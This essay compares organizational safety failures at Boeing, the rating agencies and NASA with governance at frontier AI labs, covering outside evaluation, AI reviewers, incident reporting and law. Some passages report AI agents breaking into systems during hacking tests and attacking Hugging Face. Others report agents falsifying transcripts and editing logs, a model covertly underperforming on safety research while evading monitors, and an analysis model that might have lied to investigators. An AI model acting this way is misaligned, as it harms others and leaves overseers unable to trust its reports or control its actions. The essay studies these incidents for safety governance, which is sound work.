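The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to approve the design, but it delegated much of the work to authorized representatives, Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* reports that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans by late 2013, 79 of 91 three years later, and all 91 by March 2017, when it certified the plane. The FAA had initially kept some of the safety assessments covering MCAS. The FAA engineer who recommended delegating approval of one of these assessments did not know that MCAS had become more powerful.

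Much of what Boeing's staff knew did not reach the people who needed it:

| Date | What people at Boeing knew | What the FAA learned before certification |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, and no rule required Boeing to report it |
| March 2016 | Managers had approved the more powerful MCAS | FAA test pilots found out, but the engineer reviewing the safety assessment did not |
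| 2016 | A revised hazard assessment found that a pilot who took more than 10 seconds to react could not regain control | Boeing did not submit the assessment |
| 2016 | An authorized representative was worried about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The representative did not pass this on |

The FAA could have spotted the danger if its test pilots and safety engineers had shared what they knew, so the failure was partly due to structural secrecy inside the regulator. But Boeing had also tried to keep attention away from MCAS. In June 2013, its employees planned to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to an older system because, they wrote, calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative, whose job was to look after the FAA's interests, agreed to the plan.

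Boeing told the House committee that it had not hidden MCAS. It said its employees had repeatedly identified the software to the FAA by name, called it "new" and mentioned its wider operating range. The committee's Democratic staff accepted in their report that Boeing had disclosed MCAS and that calling it part of the older system was technically accurate. But within hours of approving a redesign of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to approve removing MCAS from pilots' manuals, and the FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The staff could not tell whether Boeing had meant to deceive anyone by making the request.

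Boeing had also assumed that pilots would correct a malfunction within about four seconds, although most of them did not know that MCAS existed. Its hazard assessment therefore did not rate the software as dangerous enough to need a second sensor. This resembles Sagan's overcompensation, since Boeing relied on one safeguard and left out another. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing also argued to regulators that MCAS had worked well on a military tanker. This was weak evidence, because the tanker's version had at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could override it simply by pulling back on the stick.

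A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading had triggered MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software. The FAA had begun its own detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, but the plane was still in service in March. Several FAA engineers said the analysis was the first time they had seen a full picture of how the software worked.

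*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the process did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure".

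In this case, Boeing's own staff noticed more than the reviewers did. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. An outside reviewer who heard the engineers' questions and had the power to insist on answers could have done better without being cleverer than the engineers.

### Credit ratings before 2008

The rating agencies had a more obvious conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate those securities. A bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could go to another. Investors often relied on a top rating instead of examining the underlying mortgages.

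The agencies also depended on information about the loans from the firms selling them, and their models gave too little weight to a nationwide fall in house prices. Even an honest, unpaid agency could have made that mistake. The arithmetic for the three reviewers applies here too. If a security loses money only when three groups of mortgages all fail, and each group has a 10% chance of failing, the risk of loss is 0.1% if the groups fail independently but about 2% if a fifth of each group's chance comes from a nationwide slump that makes all three fail.

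### What outside evaluators of AI can see and say

Barkett and colleagues compare frontier labs to Boeing because the labs write their own safety policies, run most of the evaluations and interpret the results. The labs have less oversight than Boeing did in one respect, because the FAA could refuse to certify a plane but no US regulator has to approve a frontier model before release. But Boeing's representatives gave approval in the government's name, which made their work look more independent than it was. A lab's own test report is less likely to mislead people this way.

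Outside evaluators may have very little time. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. That can be enough time to answer a narrow question about how some agents behaved, but not to examine a company's whole safety process.

Wijk and colleagues had good access to data within the scope of their investigation. They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions, whereas the FAA's engineers relied heavily on documents that Boeing had written. Even raw records can be inaccurate, however, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated.

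METR does not accept payment from companies for such assessments, so OpenAI did not pay for the investigation. This removes the rating agencies' main conflict of interest but leaves another, because an evaluator who annoys a lab may not get access next time. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators to have funding that does not come from the developer and access that does not depend on its cooperation. They also point out that people learn to evaluate frontier models largely by building them, so most of the experts work at the labs. Even a well-funded outside evaluator may need a lab's staff to explain what to look for.

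OpenAI had the right to redact the investigators' post, except for a general description of the scope and terms. The company also gave feedback that led to changes in emphasis and tone. In return, the investigators could publish a statement at the top saying whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the post did not describe. This is a sensible safeguard when a lab has real secrets to protect, because it lets readers know if something important is missing, even though they might not learn what it is.

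An outside test can also weaken a lab's own checks. Before Claude's break-ins during hacking tests, Anthropic may have assumed that the partner that built the test environments had secured them, although Anthropic has not said so.

### AI systems as reviewers

Labs use AI models to review what AI agents do because a model can read every transcript, while people get bored and can't read them all. This works best when the reviewing model has a specific behavior to look for, such as an agent trying to get out of its sandbox.

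Models are much worse at judging the quality of safety research. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE* (2026) by having models pick the better of two research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. In a rerun Sarah Wang published in November 2026, newer models scored near or below chance, so reviewing ability does not seem to improve automatically as models become more capable.

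Combining weak reviewers improves accuracy only a little. If three models are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 65% of the time. Three people who are each right 77% of the time would reach 87%. In practice, three copies of one model are closer to one reviewer than to three. Models from one company also share much of their training and may miss the same problems, so their majority vote would probably be right less than 65% of the time.

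A model may also do poor work without admitting it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research than on comparable work. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect it. OpenAI thinks the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of these tasks openly. The finding does not show that models hold back when they review other models. But if one did, every copy might hold back on the same cases, and adding more copies as reviewers would give a lab false confidence. Planting known faults could reveal the problem, unless the model can tell which faults were planted.

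### Decisions that outside review has changed

Outside reviewers have sometimes influenced what developers did. Anthropic changed Claude Opus 4 after Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version, although Anthropic might have found the flaw in training anyway. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack drew partly on findings from the METR and Redwood investigators. Both cases are weaker evidence for outside review than a case in which a regulator stopped a product that its maker still wanted to sell.

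Aviation offers stronger examples. China, the European Union and Canada had already grounded the 737 MAX when the FAA did so three days after the second crash. Because each regulator could act alone, one slow regulator could not keep the plane flying everywhere. The grounding lasted more than 18 months. Boeing redesigned the MCAS software to use both sensors and agreed to describe it in pilots' manuals.

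The FAA was not fully independent of Boeing even when it was deciding whether the 737 MAX could fly again. Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests during that review. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, because the assumption made about their reaction time before the crashes had proved wrong.

The FAA also took back some of the work it had delegated, then in July 2026 restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). These certificates cover individual planes as they leave the factory, not new designs. The decision followed an eight-month review of Boeing's production and quality systems, which is better evidence of safety than a few years without a crash.

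The FAA agreed to all 14 recommendations in the inspector general's audit, but the inspector general's office still lists two as open. One is for the FAA to update its rule on adding new technology to an existing aircraft, as Boeing did with MCAS.

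## Which organizational remedies have worked, and do AI labs use them?

NASA made many of the changes that investigators recommended after Challenger, but 17 years later it lost Columbia in much the same way. The Rogers Commission had asked for a safety office independent of the shuttle program, with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA opened a headquarters safety office in July 1986. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the head of this office never received direct authority, and safety staff at NASA's centers still got their funding from the programs they were supposed to check. Government auditors criticized this arrangement in 1990, but NASA kept it. During the 1990s it also cut its safety workforce and moved more of the work to contractors.

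### Twenty-two years of falling foam

Insulating foam kept ice from forming on the shuttle's fuel tank, and the original specification allowed almost none of it to come off in flight. Some of the largest pieces came from the "bipod ramp", a wedge of foam where the tank joined the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced how NASA came to accept the damage:

| Flight | What happened | What NASA did |
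|---|---|---|
| April 1981 | Debris damaged Columbia on the first shuttle flight | Replaced more than 300 tiles |
| June 1983 | The ramp lost a piece of foam measuring 19 by 12 inches | Closed the problem after repairing the tiles, with no recorded fix for the foam |
| December 1988 | Debris from a booster knocked a tile off Atlantis, where a thick aluminum plate may have prevented a burn-through | Improved the booster's coating |
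| June 1992 | Foam from the ramp caused the largest area of tile damage so far | One office accepted the risk, and another decided there was no safety issue |
| October 2002 | Foam from the ramp damaged a booster | Declined, for the first time after a known ramp loss, to record an in-flight anomaly |
| January 2003 | Foam from the ramp hit Columbia's left wing | Declined to get pictures of the damage |

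If NASA had recorded the October 2002 foam loss as an in-flight anomaly, it would have had to fix the foam or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers, who were trying to meet a date for the space station, instead asked the tank's engineers to find the cause. The deadline for that work slipped until after two more flights.

The headquarters safety office, which NASA had created to challenge such decisions, then helped to justify this one by estimating a 99% chance that the ramp would keep its foam on a given flight. The board later found that the ramp had lost foam on about 10% of the flights with usable pictures. At that rate, the chance of losing foam on at least one of the two flights was 19%, compared with 2% under the safety office's estimate.

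### The pictures nobody took

Foam hit Columbia's wing 82 seconds after launch on January 16, 2003. Analysts noticed the strike on film the next day but couldn't see how much damage it had done. After the 1988 strike, Mission Control had asked the crew to inspect the shuttle with a camera on its robot arm. Columbia wasn't carrying the arm, so staff asked three times for pictures from military equipment. One shuttle manager called the Defense Department, which began looking for suitable cameras. Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, had the search stopped.

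Managers wanted the engineers to show that the pictures were mandatory. The engineers couldn't, because they needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was. They had also sent their request through the engineering department instead of the usual chain of command, so managers took it for a technical wish. NASA (2011) notes that standing procedures should have made these engineers a "Tiger Team" with clearly defined responsibilities, but they became an improvised Debris Assessment Team.

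On January 29 a senior official agreed to accept pictures from the military only if taking them didn't interfere with other work, and nobody took any. Columbia broke apart on February 1, killing its crew of seven. Some managers had assumed that nothing could be done about serious damage, but the board described a rescue and repair effort that might have saved the crew.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger "have not been fixed". Vaughan worked for the board and wrote most of the chapter that contains this finding, so it is not independent support for her theory. But the evidence about the foam and the safety office's funding does not depend on her interpretation.

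In *NASA Cultures* (2006), Vaughan argues that the Rogers Commission told NASA to match its launch schedule to its resources but didn't criticize the White House and Congress, which controlled those resources. Some of the reforms were good, she writes, but budget cuts and the space station's schedule later undid them. After the Columbia accident, NASA hurried to design a new safety center before the investigators published their report, then discovered that the center wasn't the independent authority the report recommended. The next flight shed another large piece of foam, although, according to BTW Media, an independent group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before that flight.

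### Organizations with few accidents

High-reliability organizations run dangerous technologies for long periods with few serious accidents. *NASA Cultures* summarizes the work of the political scientist Todd La Porte, who found that these organizations need technical skill, backups and strict quality checks. They also let people close to a problem make decisions, and reward staff for reporting errors instead of blaming them.

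The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with three organizations with good records. One was Naval Reactors, which oversees the US Navy's nuclear propulsion. By 2003 the Navy had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident. This is much better evidence of safety than 24 shuttle flights, since it rules out accident rates above about 1 in 1,800 per reactor-year at 95% confidence.

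Leaders at Naval Reactors ask for minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, managers must critically examine the proposal themselves. Staff also record the reason for every technical requirement, so a later manager is less likely to drop a rule because nobody remembers its purpose. The program had taught more than 5,000 people about the Challenger accident, while NASA was not using its own accidents to train new engineers.

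The second example was SUBSAFE, which the Navy started two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. SUBSAFE limited how deep each submarine could dive until independent checks had recertified the vessel. The third was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that reviews Air Force rockets from design to launch. The rockets it reviewed failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones.

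Unlike research on disasters, research on high-reliability organizations starts with organizations that succeeded, so it may overlook others that encouraged dissent, kept careful records and had accidents anyway. The Navy also had advantages besides its culture, including safety programs fairly well protected from budget cuts and reactor designs it could refine over decades. The rocket figures don't isolate the effect of independent review either, since the Air Force may have used more proven rockets.

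A good safety record can also be partly due to luck. Scott Sagan, who later warned about adding guards at nuclear plants, studied the safety of American nuclear weapons and found many close calls despite an excellent record. The Columbia investigators thought high-reliability research usefully described the culture NASA needed, but they also accepted Perrow's warning that extra layers of protection can add dangerous complexity.

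### Authority to stop work

NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem", but the board found that this was not true in practice. Safety staff attended the mission management meetings about Columbia but raised no objections. Permission to stop work is of little use to people who expect managers to overrule them, especially if those managers control their budget.

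In the Navy programs, an independent technical authority sets the safety requirements and decides on waivers, while program managers handle cost and schedule. In 2002 an outside task force proposed a similar arrangement for the shuttle, in which an independent safety group would hold one of three "keys" needed for a launch. Someone with a veto and no responsibility for results may block too much, and La Porte's organizations have to be good at production as well as safety.

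OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise, so it is more like NASA's safety office than a third office whose approval is required. To copy the Navy, a lab would have to give a safety office a protected budget and control over the thresholds and any exceptions to them.

How often people stop work is better evidence of their authority to do so than a policy that grants it. Labs stopped work several times in 2026, including when Anthropic froze changes to its training environments and when OpenAI paused training. But the public accounts don't show whether safety staff could have imposed these decisions on an unwilling executive.

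### Deciding in advance when to stop

A halt condition is harder to argue with if people agreed to it before they fell behind schedule. NASA had such a rule for in-flight anomalies, but the managers who wanted to launch also decided what counted as an anomaly. Labs' safety frameworks have the same weakness if the people who want to release a model can decide whether it has crossed a threshold. SUBSAFE partly solves this problem because a program manager can't change a requirement unless both the organization that owns it and the one that checks compliance approve.

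A company can also drop a halt condition, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. This is a reason for someone outside the company to hold it to the condition, particularly when competitors would benefit from a pause.

Requiring a team to show that something is safe before proceeding can help with dangers that have no written threshold. For Columbia, it would have reversed the burden of proof in the argument over the pictures, because managers would have needed evidence that the wing was sound. A team that lacks such evidence may still be able to proceed within limits. Under SUBSAFE, submarines could keep sailing at shallower depths until the Navy had the evidence it wanted. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview was a similar compromise.

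Efforts to show that a system is safe can turn into paperwork. In 1988, reviewers found that NASA's justifications for keeping hazardous parts seemed biased toward proving the design safe and sometimes ignored significant evidence against it. Kroll and colleagues warn that AI companies may also carry out risk management as an end in itself. One defense is to list, before testing, the results that would overturn the conclusion that the system is safe. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction by promising to record the conditions under which its reasoning about remaining risk would no longer hold.

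### One owner for each danger

The foam came off the tank but damaged the orbiter, the part of the shuttle that carried the crew. In 1983 the orbiter's managers therefore closed the problem by repairing the tiles, without fixing the foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that nobody in the shuttle program's management was responsible for assessing risk across the whole vehicle. One person with that responsibility would have had a clear duty to ask what a large piece of foam could do to a wing.

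Naming an owner doesn't help much if that person has conflicting jobs. One safety official at NASA's Johnson Space Center had four overlapping roles and was expected to independently assess his own activities. Owners also need to stay long enough to learn from earlier problems. The director of Naval Reactors serves at least eight years, whereas members of OpenAI's advisory group serve one-year terms.

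OpenAI has a leader for each catastrophic risk it tracks and is writing a list of behaviors that staff must escalate, but some dangers will fall outside both the tracked risks and the list. A lab could give one person the job of deciding who is responsible for any warning that nobody has claimed.

### Reporting mistakes without punishment

American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA runs for the FAA. NASA removes their names, and the FAA usually won't fine or suspend someone for an unintentional violation that they report within ten days. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. Because people choose what to report, the reports can't be used to measure how common a mistake is, but they can show that many crews are making the same one.

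Besides anonymity, people need some reason to think that a report will change something. NASA also had an anonymous reporting system for its own staff, yet the Columbia investigators found that dissenting opinions had trouble reaching top managers.

Labs have begun to share information about near misses. In May 2026 METR published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR non-public information. As in aviation's system, an outside group can compare incidents across companies, but METR depended on the companies' cooperation.

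Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public databases of AI incidents usually lack the records needed to explain an incident. For example, an agent's written reasoning might show how an attacker fooled it, but a company may not want to publish that reasoning. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs and other records and give them to investigators on request.

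Lawsuits may discourage companies from being candid. California's case against OpenAI cites the company's own admissions about losing control of its agents. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates causes rather than assigning blame, and US law bars people from using its conclusions in suits for damages. A similar rule for AI could make labs more open, though victims would find it harder to prove their case.

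### METR's call for root-cause investigations

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, METR called for independent researchers to lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the most serious incidents. It wants them to find out whether particular training runs taught an agent to misbehave, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. The researchers would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

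The inquiry in August fell well short of this. Wijk and colleagues could not even query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that even its own researchers couldn't use it. Locking the model away was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous system, but it kept investigators from testing what had caused the model's behavior. A lab could keep an isolated copy for investigators to study.

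The Columbia investigators worked for seven months and had NASA search all its available launch pictures. The search found that the ramp had lost foam twice before without anyone at NASA noticing. An investigator limited to a company's existing incident reports would have missed those losses. But even a thorough investigation can't make its remedies last, as NASA had shown after Challenger.

### Premortems

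The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the premortem in 2007. A team imagines that its project has already failed, and each member writes down possible reasons before anyone discusses them. Because finding fault is part of the task, people can raise doubts without opposing the plan, and facts known to only one person are more likely to come out. Experiments suggest that premortems make people less confident in a plan, but there is little evidence on whether they prevent disasters.

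A premortem might have helped during the space shuttle Columbia's last flight. Engineers at NASA's Langley center and elsewhere worried that the shuttle would have to land with two flat tires, but they didn't consider that it might break up during re-entry. One of them simulated landings with flat tires, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that his favorable results went to more people than his worst ones. Asking everyone to imagine that the shuttle had broken up during re-entry, and to explain why, could have drawn attention back to the wing.

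OpenAI's Safeguards Reports partly overlap with a premortem, because they describe how a model could cause severe harm. Participants in a premortem could also consider how the company's own review might fail, for instance because the monitors were switched off or an alert went to the wrong team.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the most advanced AI developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill's approach as "very light-touch".

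A large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its own framework or materially changes it without publishing a justification. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that employees can report either violation to the authorities. These rules should make it easier to see when a lab loosens a standard, though a lab can still do so if it publishes a justification.

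Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident leaves out many useful near misses. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to produce that behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack met the definition, since it injured nobody and began during a hacking test.

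The European Union's AI Act imposes broader duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. Since August 2025, they have had to evaluate and secure new models, reduce the models' risks and report serious incidents. The Act's timetable let the European Commission enforce these duties with fines from August 2026. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, a form of stop-work authority that SB 53 does not clearly give California. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that a draft of the EU's code of practice called for root-cause analysis of incidents, but that the EU had not explained how to do it.

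SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks. They must send monthly updates to the employee who made the report and tell the board each quarter about reports and responses. The monthly updates address a common weakness of internal reporting, that staff can't tell whether anyone acted on their warning.

The protections have large gaps. They exclude contractors, although labs often hire contractors to test models. If no law has been broken, the protections cover reports of catastrophic danger only from employees whose jobs involve critical safety incidents, and it isn't clear who that includes. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though the employee can also sue for damages.

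The law mainly protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company. It might not have helped Tomek Korbak or Mikita Balesni, two of the safety employees OpenAI dismissed, because their disputes with the company concerned contact with outsiders. California could extend this protection by letting staff report dangers to approved outside evaluators, with rules to protect trade secrets.

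## Where does the comparison with the space shuttle break down for AI?

Remedies borrowed from NASA, the Navy and aviation will help an AI lab only if it resembles those organizations in the ways that matter. Barkett and colleagues argue that it does, because production pressure, false comfort from past success, structural secrecy and weak outside oversight work in much the same way at a lab as they did at NASA or Boeing. They think labs are in a worse position, because NASA already had mature procedures when it drifted and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, while the labs are young companies facing all four problems at once. But they concede that these conditions are consistent with normalization and don't prove it.

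### Is AI a special case?

Kroll and colleagues also think AI developers should learn from past disasters, and they criticize the assumption that AI is too new for traditional ideas about safety to apply. They use "AI system" to mean the model together with its data, software, reviewers, managers and incentives. One of their examples is a program that hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. It used medical costs to measure how sick people were. Black patients had lower costs for the same illness because they had less access to care, so the program underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been worried about bias.

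Kroll and colleagues object to treating risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, especially when it concerns inventions that don't exist yet, because they think this distracts people from how harm arises in real organizations. Their complaint is fair when applied to arguments that never mention a particular company or network, but it is harder to reconcile with another of their lessons, that organizations underestimate risks partly because they can't imagine what might go wrong. They want development teams to include "pathological thinkers" who focus on worst cases. At a frontier lab, someone in that role would have to think about models nobody has built.

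Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a position between those of security specialists and people worried about misalignment. They see the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents mainly as security failures, and think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented that attack. They expect extra money to achieve more if labs spend it on control than on making models better behaved. They also want standards for how labs are organized and want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

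Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. This weakens one of their older arguments. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, called catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. It argued that a system with dangerous habits would misbehave in minor tasks first, leading to "immediate shutdown and redesign" before anyone trusted it with important decisions. But NASA kept flying the shuttle after its seals gave early warnings.

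### Seven differences

| Space shuttle | Frontier labs | Effect on drift |
|---|---|---|
| A design standard that came before the damage | Standards written alongside the models | More likely, and harder to prove |
| Damage that inspectors could measure | Behavior that experts interpret differently | Somewhat more likely |
| Rare launches that nobody could undo | Frequent updates that a lab can often undo | Less likely for common faults, more likely for rare ones |
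| Four years from the first burned seal to the disaster | Weeks or months | Less time for bad habits to form, but also less time to notice them |
| One public agency | Competing companies | More likely |
| An accident that investigators could reconstruct | Possibly no reliable record after a large accident | Longer-lasting |
| Managers who thought the launch was safe | Leaders who call their own work dangerous | Less likely for the overall danger, with little effect on particular anomalies |

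Labs often discover a behavior and then decide how much of it to tolerate. Barkett and colleagues write that in this situation, practices that would look deviant against a mature standard become the standard. These practices don't meet the first of the five conditions for normalized deviance, which is that an earlier standard existed, but they can be just as dangerous.

President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord in September 2026 that might supply some of the missing standards. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Even a voluntary standard can be useful evidence later if it is specific enough for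 someone to tell when a company has broken it.

The behavior of AI models is also harder to interpret than a damaged seal. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, thought the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. Kapoor and Narayanan think the agents in recent incidents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. Cotra was mostly describing what the agents were inclined to do, and Kapoor and Narayanan how much damage they could do, so the two views don't strictly contradict each other. But a manager who wants to continue can choose the more comforting view without being dishonest.

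This difference from NASA is smaller than it looks. Inspectors could measure erosion to a thousandth of an inch, but managers' and engineers' estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle still differed by a factor of about 1,000.

### Faster updates and faster mistakes

NASA flew 24 shuttle missions in the nearly five years before the Challenger disaster. A popular AI model can have a million conversations in a day, so a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 100 times. A lab can then withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

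Kroll and colleagues describe how technology companies already manage software that changes constantly. In site reliability engineering, leaders agree in advance on how much failure they will accept, called an error budget. For example, a service that promises to work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it is down for longer, the company can delay new features until the service is more stable. Executives can often override the delay, but companies deliberately make this difficult and require a review afterward.

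This is good evidence that rapid change doesn't have to erode a standard. But Kroll and colleagues note that reliability engineers accept "the right amount" of failure, while safety engineers try to avoid certain losses altogether. A lab shouldn't have a monthly budget for attacks on other companies. It could have one for milder events, such as brief escapes from a sandbox, and stop testing when the budget runs out.

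Frequent updates also create more chances to relax a standard. A lab that approved an update every week would hold 24 reviews in under six months. Staff may check each update less carefully because they expect they can reverse it, but withdrawing a model doesn't undo a break-in it has already carried out.

The time between warning and accident can also be much shorter. NASA had more than four years between the first eroded O-ring and the loss of Challenger, while OpenAI had 46 days between its staff's sighting in May and the break-in at Hugging Face. Precedents take time to accumulate, and after 46 days most people will still remember the original rule. A fast failure is therefore more likely to be an ordinary mistake or a breakdown in communication than normalization of deviance. It also gives outsiders little chance to step in.

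This could get worse if AI development is speeding up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of models. In September, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Amodei has a large stake in the industry, but if his forecast is even roughly right, reform at NASA's pace would be far too slow, since NASA's safety office still lacked proper independence 17 years after Challenger.

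### Do competitors make drift worse?

NASA faced schedule and budget pressure, but no rival was about to launch its own shuttle if NASA waited. A lab that delays a model may lose customers to another lab, and governments treat AI as a contest between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues think this pressure has few precedents outside wartime.

The pressure to move quickly would remain even without commercial competition. Kroll and colleagues point out that before the Chernobyl disaster, the Soviet leadership demanded faster construction of nuclear plants and the industry ignored hazards in its haste. During the Cold War, the US Navy cut safety-critical work from an overhaul of the submarine Scorpion to return it to service sooner, and it later sank.

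In an older essay, Kapoor and Narayanan treat unsafe competition between companies as a familiar problem that regulation can solve, as it did for steamboats, mines and meatpacking. They also argue that safety can help a company commercially. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and it is usually obvious which company's car caused a crash. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that social media went differently, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm harmed someone. The Hugging Face attack was fairly easy to trace to OpenAI, but a gradual loss of oversight inside a lab would be much harder for customers to detect or punish.

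Competition for staff can improve safety. A seal specialist at Thiokol probably had few comparable employers to move to, but Kroll and colleagues note that leading AI experts move between companies according to how seriously each seems to take safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, but also admits that a leading lab accelerates the whole field.

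### Could anyone investigate a large AI accident?

Investigators of a small AI accident may have better evidence than the Rogers Commission had for Challenger. Agents leave detailed transcripts, and a lab that has kept the model can run it again under different conditions, whereas the commission could not repeat the launch.

But Platformer reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack repeatedly tried to edit the logs of their actions, mostly without success. The investigators from METR and Redwood also relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyze thousands of pages of transcripts, and wrote that they could not rule out that it had lied to them. More capable agents might succeed in changing the record, and a severe enough accident might destroy it or leave nobody able to investigate.

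Kapoor and Narayanan's continuity hypothesis is a partial answer. They think the incidents of 2026 support it, because the public learned about rogue agents while the agents were still too weak and clumsy to do serious harm. A series of small accidents is decent evidence that some dangers will become visible early, but it is weaker evidence about agents that can hide what they do. Early warnings also help only if companies act on them. If they don't, and a large accident leaves no reliable record, drift could continue without the kind of correction that followed Challenger.

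### Can people normalize a danger they keep warning about?

In Vaughan's account, the managers who approved Challenger's launch believed it was safe, whereas in 2026 many people building frontier AI said publicly that their own work might be catastrophic.

At Thiokol, the worry had been mostly among engineers, but in AI it has reached the top of Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a staff letter from July that warned of "a real risk" that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and Platformer later put the number at nearly 1,400. It said competition puts each company under pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort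 to develop the tools needed to slow AI progress deliberately, but it did not call for an immediate slowdown.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon called both companies irresponsible. Coxon thinks researchers see the hazards clearly but continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

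Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that neither company immediately responded to a request for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension."

These statements are strong evidence against normalization of deviance as the reason these people keep building AI. Someone who thinks a project has a 10% chance of killing everyone has not come to see it as safe. A better explanation is that they have weighed the risk and decided to continue.

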